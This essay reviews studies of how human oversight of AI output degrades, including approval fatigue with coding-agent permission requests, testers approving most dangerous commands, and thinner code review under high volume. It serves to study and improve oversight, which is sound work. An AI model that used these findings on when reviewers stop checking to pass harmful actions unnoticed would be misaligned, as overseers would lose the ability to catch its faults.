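Hurried people may also accept an AI's answer because that is quicker than working out their own. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) tested this with logic puzzles in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. In each puzzle, people used a sick alien's symptoms and a list of rules to choose the best of several medicines. In the larger of two experiments, 316 people solved as many puzzles as they could in 20 minutes. Some saw two clocks, one counting down the session and the other a recommended 60 seconds for each puzzle. When the 60 seconds were up, the numbers on the second clock turned red, but people could keep working on the puzzle.

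Some people worked without AI. Others saw an AI's recommendation with a one-line reason, either along with the puzzle or after giving their own answer, which they could then change. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a less suitable one that still worked 20%, and a wrong one 20%. In the table, a less suitable medicine earns half a point, and "poor advice" is any recommendation other than the best medicine.

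| | Seconds per puzzle, without and with clocks | Score, without and with clocks | Poor advice followed, without and with clocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 86, 44 | 66%, 51% | – |
| AI's advice first | 76, 41 | 77%, 74% | 41%, 59% |
| Own answer first | 79, 55 | 79%, 76% | 36%, 44% |

When the advice came first, people under time pressure followed 59% of the poor advice, compared with 41% for people without it. If following advice counts as approving it, time pressure cut the catch rate, the share of poor advice rejected, from 59% to 41%. The score fell by only three points, probably because hurried people also accepted more of the good advice. A manager who looked only at the score would hardly notice the drop in the catch rate, and it would be even harder to see with a better AI. If 20 outputs in 1,000 were faulty, the same drop would let through about four more faults, or 0.4% of all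 outputs.

Relying on the AI made sense for these participants, because it would have scored 70% alone, while people working under time pressure without it scored 51%. But a reviewer's job is to catch the AI's mistakes, and these participants caught nearly a third fewer of them.

They may not have trusted the AI any more than the others did. Half of the poor recommendations were for medicines that worked, so someone who checked only that the medicine worked would have accepted them. Swaroop and colleagues recorded people's answers but not which rules they read, so it's hard to tell whether people were relying on the advice or gathering less evidence.

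In their other experiment, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts, with clocks shown in every second one. When the advice came first, the share of poor advice that people followed rose from 51% to 56% with the clocks, which was not statistically significant. One reason may be that people kept up the pace after a timed shift, even once the clocks were gone. If reviewers do the same, hurrying through a backlog could make them less careful afterwards, though the shifts were too short to tell how long the habit lasts.

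*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) found a smaller difference when people used AI advice to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. On a scale from 0 (complete disagreement with the AI) to 1 (complete agreement), reliance averaged 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it, across 280 estimates in each condition. These averages include both good and bad advice, so the extra reliance wasn't necessarily harmful. Confidence was 3.65 out of 5 without time pressure and 3.63 with it, so asking people how sure they were would not have revealed the increased reliance.

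### Ignoring the advice

Time pressure can also make people use advice less. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) separated the time people had to study a problem before seeing the AI's suggestion from the time they had to make a final decision after seeing it. People were more likely to follow the suggestion when they had longer to make the final decision. The effect of having less time to study the problem first depended on the task.

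A likely explanation is that reading a suggestion and comparing it with one's own answer takes time, so people with only a few seconds keep the answer they have. Cao and colleagues found that people generally stuck to their first answers. If the same applies to review, a developer with ten seconds left may ignore an automated checker's comments on a change. Reading is also likely to take longer with today's language models, which can produce a page of argument where the AI in the alien puzzles gave one line.

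Hurried people may tend to keep whichever answer they have first, which would reconcile these results. Swaroop and colleagues describe an AI's recommendation as an anchor, a starting point that people move away from only with effort, and they expect people to stop adjusting sooner when time is short. People who answer before seeing the advice are instead anchored to their own answer. This doesn't fully explain the results, because people in the alien puzzles who had answered first also followed slightly more poor advice under time pressure. Still, reviewers nearly always see the AI's output before forming their own view, so time pressure should usually push them towards approval.

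Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, tested a bag search in which advice came either before or after people inspected each bag themselves. People had 4.5 or 9 seconds per bag and worked with a highly reliable aid, a less reliable one or none. The shorter limit harmed the performance of people without an aid, but it harmed those with an aid only when the advice came first.

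That is a good reason to have reviewers judge first and see the AI's verdict afterwards, but the aid was still of limited use. People using the aid mostly did worse than it would have done alone, so they probably overruled it more often when it was right than when it was wrong.

Judging first also takes longer. In the alien puzzles, people working against the clock took 55 seconds when they answered first and 41 when the advice came first. The extra time may be worthwhile on difficult items. Swaroop and colleagues found that, on hard puzzles under time pressure, the half of participants who followed poor advice most often scored 70% when they answered first and 55% when they saw the advice first. The other half did about equally well either way. This analysis was exploratory, so the result needs to be tested separately.

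A teacher can easily mark an answer before looking at the AI's mark, but someone reviewing an AI-written program might have to write much of it themselves to form an independent view.

Mistakes and targets were common in several of these experiments. Half the bags in the mouse-window search contained a weapon, and the AI in the alien puzzles gave poor advice 40% of the time. Reviewers of a good AI system, however, may have little time and few faults to find. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* calls the interaction between expectations about rare targets and demands for speed underexplored. Time pressure might do more damage when faults are rare, because people who expect to find nothing already stop looking early.

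### Whether more time is enough

In the first experiment on rare targets, Wolfe and colleagues found that people gave up in less time than they needed, on average, to find a target. In its searches for guns and knives, the same group tried to slow people down by showing a warning when someone cleared bags too quickly compared with how long that person usually took to find a weapon. According to *Errors in Low Prevalence Visual Search* (2010), a conference abstract, these "speeding tickets" made people take about 0.7 seconds longer to clear a bag. They still missed 40% of the weapons when 2% of bags had one, the same share that people without warnings missed when 1% of bags did.

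Becker and colleagues cite this research as evidence that a delay before answering doesn't eliminate the low-prevalence effect. But the warnings made people answer later, not necessarily search for longer. Fleck and Mitroff point out that people could have avoided a warning by starting their search later, and that tracking their own speed gave them a second task. The extra 0.7 seconds may also have been too short to break the habit of answering "no".

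A fixed minimum delay has had mixed results. It removed the effect of rarity when the target differed from everything around it in a simple feature, such as colour. There, people seem to miss targets mainly by pressing the wrong key, and a pause gives them time to stop themselves. The delay did not remove the effect when people had to tell similar shapes apart, where misses seem to come from ending the search too early. Someone who has decided there is nothing to find can simply wait for the delay to end.

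The benefit of extra time therefore depends on how people use it and on the kind of fault. *Errors in visual search* concludes that people may miss clearly visible targets almost at random, and that such misses may be hard to reduce without more time and attention. People are more likely to miss a target consistently if it is harder to see. If a reviewer misses 30% of faults at random, a second, independent look that is just as careful would cut this to 9%, but if the reviewer misses the same 30% every time, a second look finds nothing new. A developer who doesn't know that a function is unsafe won't find out by rereading the code for another five minutes, but might by reading the function's documentation instead.

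### Time as a sign of care

Careful checking takes longer, so time spent can be a result of care as well as a cause of it. Becker's students, for example, took longer to answer "no" when the search included known targets, although the time allowed was the same.

A link between speed and misses is hard to interpret. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment on searching for rare tools, people who had no key to correct their answers responded 0.23 seconds faster on the trials leading up to a miss than on those leading up to a tool they found. The speed may have caused the misses, or people may have both sped up and missed the tool because they had stopped expecting one. Programmers also spend longer on tasks where they find a defect in an AI's work, but they may spend some of that time dealing with the defect.

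Faster work isn't always worse. The English breast screeners sped up over a long session with no clear fall in the share of cancers they caught. A manager can still be fairly sure that someone who takes 20 seconds to approve an output that needs a six-minute check hasn't done the check. But if the manager requires six minutes per output, reviewers can comply by leaving each one open on the screen, and the manager can no longer tell from the recorded times who is checking.

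## Recruiters and teachers checking AI judgements: the effect of trust

A reviewer who approves an output in 20 seconds may be short of time or may trust the AI. "Trust" can mean an attitude, which researchers measure by asking people how much they trust a system. It can also mean an expectation about faults, such as the belief that 1% of outputs are wrong, or a behaviour, such as following the AI's advice without checking it. These often occur together. In the flight simulators, people who reported more trust in the software monitored it less well. But someone can dislike an AI system, expect it to be right and approve its work unread, so people who report little trust may not be checking carefully.

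### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua describes an early experiment on how an AI's quality affects its users. He hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelancing website. Each judged from 44 CVs which candidates were good enough at maths to interview for a software engineering job. Dell'Acqua built the CVs from an OECD survey that tested people's skills, so he knew each candidate's real maths score. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

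Some recruiters had no AI. The others got recommendations from an algorithm that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time, depending on their group, and were told in their instructions roughly how accurate it was. After 12 practice CVs with feedback, they judged the remaining 32 without feedback. The averages below are adjusted for differences between recruiters.

| Algorithm's accuracy | Recommendations followed | Seconds per CV | Correct decisions |
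|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | – | 20 | 72% |
| 75% | 53% | 30 | 75% |
| 85% | 74% | 19 | 74% |
| Always right | 85% | 19 | 85% |

Recruiters with the 75% algorithm spent about ten seconds longer on each CV than the other groups and followed far fewer recommendations. This fits the idea that people check less when they expect fewer faults. But recruiters had to click to reveal each section of a CV, and the 75% and 85% groups did not differ reliably in how often they clicked. The 75% group seems to have spent the extra time thinking about the same information.

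Dell'Acqua also concludes that recruiters were less accurate with the better algorithm, but the evidence is weak. The two groups' shares of correct decisions differed by one percentage point, which could easily be chance (p = 0.5). The 75% group's advantage was clearer on a measure that also accounted for the recruiters' confidence, but it was only borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments).

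We can estimate the catch rates from the table, because a decision is right only if the recruiter follows a right recommendation or overrules a wrong one. Recruiters with the 85% algorithm overruled 26% of its recommendations and got 74% of their decisions right, so they must have rejected about half of the wrong recommendations and 22% of the right ones. The same calculation for the 75% algorithm gives a catch rate of about 95% and a false rejection rate of 31%. That catch rate is hard to believe, since recruiters working alone got more than a quarter of their decisions wrong, so the published averages may not be exactly consistent with each other. It is still plausible that recruiters who expected more faults rejected more recommendations, both wrong and right.

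Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, notes that the 85% algorithm would have done much better without the recruiters, who lowered its accuracy to 74%. He also notes that the descriptions of the two algorithms differed in wording as well as percentage. Recruiters read that the better one had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and that the worse one had performed "well" and made "some", so the wording may have affected them more than the numbers did. Collins doubts that the accuracy result would replicate but has more confidence in the results on time and effort. The HBS AI Institute, where Dell'Acqua is a postdoctoral fellow, counts the experiment among its foundational research. The experiment is probably most safely treated as an early sign that people spend less time checking a system they believe is more accurate.

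### Teachers told that an AI gave the mark

The recruiters' groups had different algorithms and different beliefs about them. To isolate the effect of belief, *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) kept the mark the same and changed only who had supposedly given it. This is the experiment with teachers that Monash Business School publicised.

Each of 1,339 teachers in Greece saw one student's exercise marked 5 out of 10, with a list showing which of the five answers were correct. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. Others saw an exercise with only one correct answer, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The researchers randomly attributed the mark to a colleague or to an AI, then asked the teachers what mark they would give.

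When the mark was too harsh, teachers ended up an average of 1.38 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had given it, and 1.58 points if they thought an AI had. Keeping the mark of 5 would have left them 3 points off, so both groups corrected roughly half of the error. The difference between the groups was 0.20 points, or about 14% of the colleague group's average error. After adjusting for the teachers' subject, county and background, the difference was 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22%. These percentages compare the size of the remaining errors, not the number of teachers who corrected the mark.

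The label made no reliable difference for lenient marks. The interval (−0.63 to 0.41) is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, but in a combined analysis the label mattered more when the mark was harsh.

The teachers corrected less of the harsh error when they thought it came from an AI than when they thought it came from a colleague, even though they viewed AI marking unfavourably. On scales from −5 to 5, they rated their willingness to let AI grade students at −1.0 and its ethical acceptability at −1.3. They also rated the supposed AI marker as less able than the supposed colleague.

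Megalokonomou suggests that people take an AI's strictness as a sign of competence. In the study's statistical analysis, perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the label's effect on harsh marks. But that explanation requires the AI label to make the marker seem more able, and on average teachers rated the marker less able when it was labelled as AI. Teachers also gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so they may have been justifying the mark they chose. We therefore don't really know why they deferred.

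The effect appeared mainly among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or were confident with technology. Some of the differences between these groups and other teachers could be due to chance, but the results give employers little reason to assume that people who are confident with technology will review AI output more strictly.

The list of correct answers made the fair mark easy to work out, so the experiment mostly measured how willing teachers were to overrule a mark. It can't separate complacency from automation bias, because a teacher's mark doesn't show whether they had read the list. Each teacher also saw only one mark, which was always wrong, so we can't tell from the experiment how trust builds up over hundreds of correct marks.

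### What people learn from seeing mistakes

If people check less because they expect few faults, showing them more faults should make them expect more faults. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested how mistakes affect people's willingness to use an AI in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. They had 577 US adults watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five of them. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on further diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

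Average bids were 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. The researchers expected failures on simple diagrams to discourage people more than failures on complex ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

People seem to have adjusted their bids less than the failures warranted. Someone who expected the tool to keep failing at the same rate, and wanted only to maximise their average winnings, would have bid up to 45, 35 and 25 cents, a drop of 20 cents. The actual drop was 6 cents. However, participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves, and doubts about their ability could have lowered the bids and narrowed the differences between them.

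Nobody in this experiment could inspect a diagram and reject it, so we can't tell whether people who had seen more failures would have checked more carefully. Someone who bids less might become a stricter reviewer, or might just stop using the tool. But the results support the assumption that seeing faults changes what people expect, at least for failure rates between 10% and 50%. They also suggest that people who mistake seeded faults for the AI's own may avoid a system that works well.

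People sometimes fail to learn from evidence that an AI is wrong. The trade publication DHInsights describes experiments in which an AI wrongly told doctors that some patients were less sensitive to a treatment than others. The doctors kept believing this even though the patients' results contradicted it. In one experiment the treatment had no effect, and the doctors didn't notice that either. Seeded faults may therefore do little to lower trust unless reviewers recognise them.

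Experts can also trust AI too little. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that seeing the predictions did not improve their performance on average. Dell'Acqua's recruiters overruled 15% of the recommendations from an algorithm that was never wrong. An employer should find out whether its reviewers already reject too many sound outputs before trying to make them more suspicious.

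### Having to answer for the result

People may check more carefully if they have to justify their decisions, even if they trust the AI as much as before. Le and Kunz, in *When humans stop thinking*, tested this in six experiments in which a total of 1,370 people imagined doing service and marketing jobs. In one, they reviewed four AI-written social media posts for a clothing shop. Two posts had mistakes, such as a claim that the shop was open around the clock. Some people read that they had to verify everything thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager. Others read that they only needed to do a basic check and that no manager would look at the posts.

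People who felt less accountable scored higher on a questionnaire about complacency. Each extra point was associated with about 75% higher odds of approving one wrong post and 60% higher odds of approving the other. Scores were not reliably associated with approval of the two correct posts. This suggests that more complacent people were worse at telling wrong posts from correct ones, not just more willing to approve posts. But if nearly everyone approved the correct posts, greater willingness to approve could also explain the result.

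The evidence that accountability improves decisions is less direct. Once Le and Kunz controlled for the complacency scores, accountability had no detectable further effect on which posts people approved. They also appear to have analysed how accountable people felt, rather than which instructions people were randomly given. A conscientious person might both feel more accountable and check more carefully, whatever the instructions. The results therefore don't establish how many more faults an employer would catch by making reviewers accountable.

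In another experiment, people reviewed an email for a car dealership in which the AI had wrongly extended an online offer to customers in the showroom. Those who felt less accountable were more complacent, but they did not trust the AI's expertise any more than the others did. This suggests that an employer could get reviewers to check more without persuading them that the AI is unreliable.

The kind of accountability may matter too. When participants imagined their company would judge them on following its procedures, the more complacent ones were more inclined to accept wrong output. Complacency made no detectable difference when they imagined being judged on results. If this holds in real jobs, a reviewer who only has to tick every box on a form may still miss faults. But participants had no real job or reputation to lose, and at least half the outputs they reviewed were wrong.

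### When a careful check pays

Reviewers often lose much less from a missed fault than their employer or the public does, which may be why accountability matters. Suppose that a careful check costs a reviewer c in time and effort, and that p is the share of outputs the reviewer believes are faulty. Let D be the gain in catch rate from checking carefully instead of glancing, and let L be the reviewer's own loss from a missed fault. A careful check then saves the reviewer p × D × L on average, so it pays if

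p × D × L > c,

or, rearranged,

p > c / (D × L).

The right-hand side is the *break-even fault rate*. If c is £1, D is 0.5 and L is £100, the rate is 2%. A reviewer who believes that 1% of outputs are faulty then has no personal reason to check carefully, because each check costs £1 and saves only 50p on average. If L is £1,000, the break-even rate falls to 0.2%, and the same reviewer should check every output. Any minimum fault rate therefore depends on the stakes and on how far the reviewer has to answer for mistakes.

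In Dell'Acqua's simple theoretical model, a person who makes the effort to check always gets the right answer, but makes that effort only if the chance that the AI is wrong is high enough to justify it. As the AI becomes more accurate, fewer cases are doubtful enough to be worth checking.

His recruiters are a rough example. If the bonus rose evenly with accuracy, each correct decision was worth about 63 cents, while ten seconds of work cost about 11 cents at the average hourly rate. Even if ten more seconds always revealed a wrong recommendation, they would pay off only if more than 18% of recommendations were wrong. That threshold falls between the two algorithms' fault rates of 15% and 25%, and recruiters spent the extra ten seconds only with the worse algorithm. But they were paid for a full hour either way and may have cared about pleasing the client, so the match could be a coincidence.

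People don't always respond to the fault rate as the rule implies. In the flight simulator, participants caught about the same share of failures at both constant levels of reliability. The rule describes when checking is worthwhile for the reviewer, but a reviewer may misjudge the fault rate or never weigh the effort of checking against its benefit.

### How justified trust can let more faults through

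Accurate trust in an AI can lead a reviewer to catch fewer faults. Suppose that a glance catches 20% of faults and a careful check catches 70%, with the same costs as before (£1 for a check and £100 for a missed fault). At a fault rate of 3%, a check is worth its cost, so the reviewer checks carefully and misses 9 of the 30 faults in every 1,000 outputs. If the AI improves to a fault rate of 1.9%, a check is no longer worth its cost, so the reviewer only glances and misses about 15 of the 19 faults. As the AI improves further, the number missed stays above 9 until the fault rate falls to about 1.1%.

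Whether this reviewer is complacent depends on whose losses we count. If a missed fault costs the employer £10,000 and a check still costs £1, the employer's break-even rate is 0.02%. The employer would want every output checked carefully, although the reviewer is acting sensibly given their own possible losses. These costs also affect how much evidence the reviewer should require before rejecting an output.

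An employer can make checking worthwhile by raising the share of faulty outputs that reviewers see, increasing what reviewers lose when they miss a fault, making checks easier, or helping reviewers catch more faults when they check. Requiring them to reject 5% of outputs wouldn't by itself give them a reason to look more closely, because they could choose those outputs at random.

Under this rule, seeded faults help only if missing one costs the reviewer something. Suppose that 1% of real outputs are faulty and the other costs stay the same. If a missed seed costs the reviewer £100, as much as a missed real fault, checking pays once seeds make up about 1% of the queue. If a missed seed costs only £10, seeds have to make up about 11%. If a missed seed costs nothing, no number of seeds will make checking worthwhile. Seeds may still change what people notice, as they did for Becker's students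 who got no feedback.

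## Reviewing the work of coding agents

Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* missed most of the silent defects in an AI coding agent's work, even though two thirds of its outputs were faulty. Each of the 36 participants did six short Python tasks with the agent, which the researchers had set up to write correct code in two tasks, code with a silent defect in two, and code with a visible failure in two. *Looks Fine to Me* comes close to testing whether programmers review well when most of the code they receive is wrong, as they should if people check harder when they expect more faults.

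Every task came with automatic checks that the code had to pass before the participant could hand it in. Code with a visible failure did not pass, and a comment explained why, but code with a silent defect passed even though it broke one of the requirements. In a billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent.

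Participants did two rounds of three tasks, with one task of each kind per round. In the first round they fixed 10 of the 36 silent defects (27.8%). The researchers then showed them the results for their three solutions, and in the second round participants fixed 18 of 35 (51.4%). Everybody saw their results, so we can't tell whether the improvement came from seeing them or from practice. One participant, who had failed a task they thought had gone well, began to suspect a trap and checked more thoroughly afterwards. Developers seldom find out so soon what they have missed, so the first round is probably the better guide to ordinary work.

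Participants didn't know how many outputs would be faulty, and they could learn little about the fault rate from only six. The visible failures may have strengthened their faith in the automatic checks, which caught every one of them. But half of the code that passed the checks at the first attempt was also faulty. Few employers could seed that many faults into a real queue, and even that many weren't enough to produce good reviews here. No participants worked at a lower fault rate, so the experiment doesn't show whether the high rate helped at all.

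### Checking the wrong things

Participants rarely accepted code without looking at it. In 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent defect, they did something beyond running the required checks, such as trying the code on another example. The table shows how far their checking went.

| Share of tasks with a silent defect in which the participant | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Did any extra checking | 92% | 91% |
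| Checked something related to the requirements | 50% | 63% |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 42% | 57% |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 31% | 54% |
| Fixed the defect, by any route | 28% | 51% |

People did extra checking equally often in both rounds, but in the second round they seem to have chosen better checks and understood the results better. Only the gains in the last two rows were statistically significant. In the billing task, rerunning the supplied example would not expose the ignored refunds, but testing a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. In five cases, participants ran a test that exposed the defect but did not realise what the result meant.

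In about four fifths of the misses, participants never produced any evidence of the defect, as far as the researchers could observe. Requiring them to reject more code would hardly have helped, because they had found nothing to object to. Skill seems to have mattered more. Participants who called themselves advanced Python programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects, compared with 39% for intermediate programmers and 17% for beginners, though only seven participants were advanced and six were beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

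The kind of defect mattered too. Nine of 12 participants fixed the refund error, but only one of 12 fixed code that wrongly merged back-to-back classes in a timetable. Testing with refund errors alone would have made these reviewers look fairly reliable.

Participants usually couldn't tell when they had failed. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Seeing their first results barely lowered their average confidence on these tasks, from 4.17 to 4.09.

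Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. The 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking 0.93 points higher on average for the task where they fixed it. But they gave these ratings afterwards, so finding a defect may have made them feel thorough. People also spent longer on tasks in which they found the defect (10.8 minutes, including the time spent fixing it, against 5.8).

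### The task after a visible failure

The researchers expected a visible failure to make people more suspicious of the agent's next output. Overall, it made no difference, as participants fixed 38.9% of silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round and 40% of those that came after it. This comparison is imperfect because each participant did the three kinds of task in the same order in both rounds. By the second round, even those who met the silent defect first had already seen a visible failure.

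A difference appeared when the researchers split the later tasks by how recent the failure was. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after a visible failure. When one correct output came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11 (9.1%). A test that allowed for each person contributing up to two tasks gave p = 0.046, and the difference remained after an adjustment for how hard each task was. (The two groups add up to 13 fixed defects, one fewer than the 40% implies.)

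One explanation is that a failure makes people more careful and a single success makes them relax again. This fits what some regular AI users told the researchers in earlier interviews. One said an invented citation had "snapped me out of it", and another had stopped checking after repeated good results.

But if people had merely relaxed, they should have gone back to fixing about 39% of the defects, like those who had not yet seen a failure in that round. For relaxation to explain the 9.1%, one correct output would have to make them far worse at fixing defects than if they had never seen the failure. That figure comes from six people, so chance or a weak group of programmers seems more likely to account for much of the gap. The researchers also call the result suggestive.

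If the effect is real and this brief, a seeded fault would keep reviewers careful for little more than the next output. The effect of the bursts of targets in the bag searches lasted somewhat longer, for a few dozen images.

### Approving an agent's commands

Coding agents also ask for permission while they work, for instance to run a command or change a file. A developer may answer dozens of these requests in a session, mostly about harmless steps. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of permission requests, and described an "approval fatigue" in which people stop paying close attention. By August, users accepted 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

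Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click without reading, but it also says most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands. A careful reviewer would approve those. The figure also covers only requests that people still see. Almost half of active command-line users had written rules that let the agent run some commands without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off.

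Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval. Anthropic concludes that people scrutinise plans more often, which is plausible. But a plan also gives people much more to disagree with than a single command does, and they may reject a plan because they want the work done differently.

Anthropic also ran an experiment in which it knew which request was dangerous. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and didn't tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

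This is probably the closest an experiment has come to the situation that worries people about AI oversight, in which one serious fault follows a long run of harmless requests. The drop from 17% to 5% is what we'd expect if safe requests make people careless, but it could also come from tiredness or differences between the testers. Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point. Even if it did, people who approve requests quickly get through more of them, so those who had passed 50 may have been less careful from the start.

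However, long runs of safe requests can't explain most of the misses. Even early in a session, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. They may have arrived with the habit of clicking "yes", failed to recognise the danger, or seen little reason to care. They worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own files at risk, so developers on their own machines might do better.

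Anthropic published the results in an announcement that it was replacing manual approval with an automated check by default, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused only six commands that the check would have allowed, so adding their refusals would have raised the share caught by about half a percentage point. For requests like these, an employer may gain more by automating the check than by trying to keep people attentive. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

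### What experienced users do

Many users stop approving individual actions as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions. Among people with about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.)

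Anthropic interprets this as users changing their method as they gain experience, from checking each action beforehand to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. That would be sensible, because nobody can read hundreds of requests closely.

The interruptions are weak evidence that people are watching carefully, though. Someone who is asked to approve each action can stop the agent by refusing one, while someone who has switched approvals off can only interrupt. Interruptions should therefore become more common as people switch approvals off, even if they pay no more attention than before. People interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information in about a third of cases, and because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. These data don't measure what share of harmful actions people stopped.

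The experienced users may also have been enthusiasts who were willing to let the agent run from the start. Anthropic counted only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025 and published the results the following February, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was using the agent about five times a day.

People may also step in less because the agent needs less help. Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

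### Rising approvals in open-source projects

The same problem of interpretation arises when people review finished code. Developers usually submit a change as a *pull request*, which someone else reviews before it becomes part of the program. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, studied pull requests that five coding agents had submitted to public projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, between January and July 2025. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of them, for a total of 11,429 reviews.

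Yu and colleagues split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half, and found that the average approval rate rose from 30.5% to 36.6%. The rate rose for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28%, and didn't change for the rest. Among the 173 people with at least 20 reviews, it rose from 28% in the first tenth of their reviews to 43% in the last. The rise was gradual, with no sign that people suddenly stopped checking.

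Either complacency or better code could explain the rise in approvals. Suppose that 77% of pull requests need changes, and that reviewers reject 90% of these and approve everything else. They then approve about 31% of all pull requests. Approvals would rise to about 37% if either the share needing changes fell to 70% or the catch rate fell to 82%. Yu and colleagues could not tell these cases apart because they didn't know how many pull requests were faulty, and they acknowledge that better agent code may have contributed.

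They did rule out that reviewers had become more lenient towards everyone, because approvals of pull requests written by people showed no clear trend over the same months. They also found that approvals of the agents' pull requests rose with a reviewer's experience and hardly at all with the calendar date. If the agents had simply improved with each release, approvals should have risen with the date.

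Reviewers could still approve more code without becoming less careful if they get better at using the agents. People who work with an agent for months learn to write clearer instructions and to give it the jobs it does well, so the code they receive would improve with their own experience, regardless of the date.

The approval rate is also hard to interpret because reviewers on GitHub can comment or request changes several times before they approve. A rate of 30.5% means about 2.3 other reviews for each approval, and 36.6% means about 1.7. The higher rate may therefore mean that reviewers approved mostly the same pull requests after fewer rounds of changes.

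Yu and colleagues also checked reviewers' comments for signs of declining effort. The comments did not become shorter, less varied or less specific, averaging 17.6 words in the first tenth of people's reviews and 17.5 in the last. This is mild evidence against complacency, but someone who approves code without reading it usually leaves no comment to analyse.

### Three times as much code

Having more code to review can make reviewers less thorough, even if they trust the AI no more than before. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI.

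The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%. Automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

These percentages make the reviewers look more careless than they probably were. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 at the end. The number with a comment from a human reviewer therefore rose from 39 to about 65, and the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer left comments in about three reviews a month throughout, and approved about twice as many pull requests without comment. People seem to have done roughly as much detailed reviewing as before and waved through or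 skipped most of the extra code. (Some silent approvals may have followed a careful reading, of course.)

The volume of code explains the decline better than trust in the AI does. If trust had been the main cause, reviewers should have looked less closely at the AI's code than at other people's. But when He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments. They also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the final merge, and were no less likely to have a human reviewer. However, the company's labels may have been inaccurate, and AI-written changes may have been harder to review in ways the comparison missed.

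*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a study of public AI projects on GitHub, found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI authorship. The rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight percentage points lower. This difference disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors, whose work gets less review, account for most of the gap.

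Developers surveyed in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said that AI had brought more and larger pull requests and pressure to produce more. They said this could lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. Those who used AI to help them review did not find it any easier to keep up.

It is unclear whether the thinner review at He and colleagues' company let more faults through. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change stayed about the same. In the two weeks after an AI-written change went in, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. He and colleagues regard this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say slower damage is still possible. Both measures leave out faults that nobody has noticed yet, and the AI reviewers may have caught some of what people no longer looked for.

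## Rejection rates in public decisions: what they can show

Spanish officials accept risk scores from software about as often as developers accept coding agents' requests, and a wrong score can lead to a death. The best-known system is VioGén, which the Interior Ministry runs for women who report violence by a current or former partner. A police officer fills in a questionnaire, and the software adds up the weighted answers and assigns one of five risk levels, from negligible to extreme. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that at higher levels police patrol and track the man's movements, and that extreme cases get 24-hour surveillance. Women at lower levels mainly get follow-up calls.

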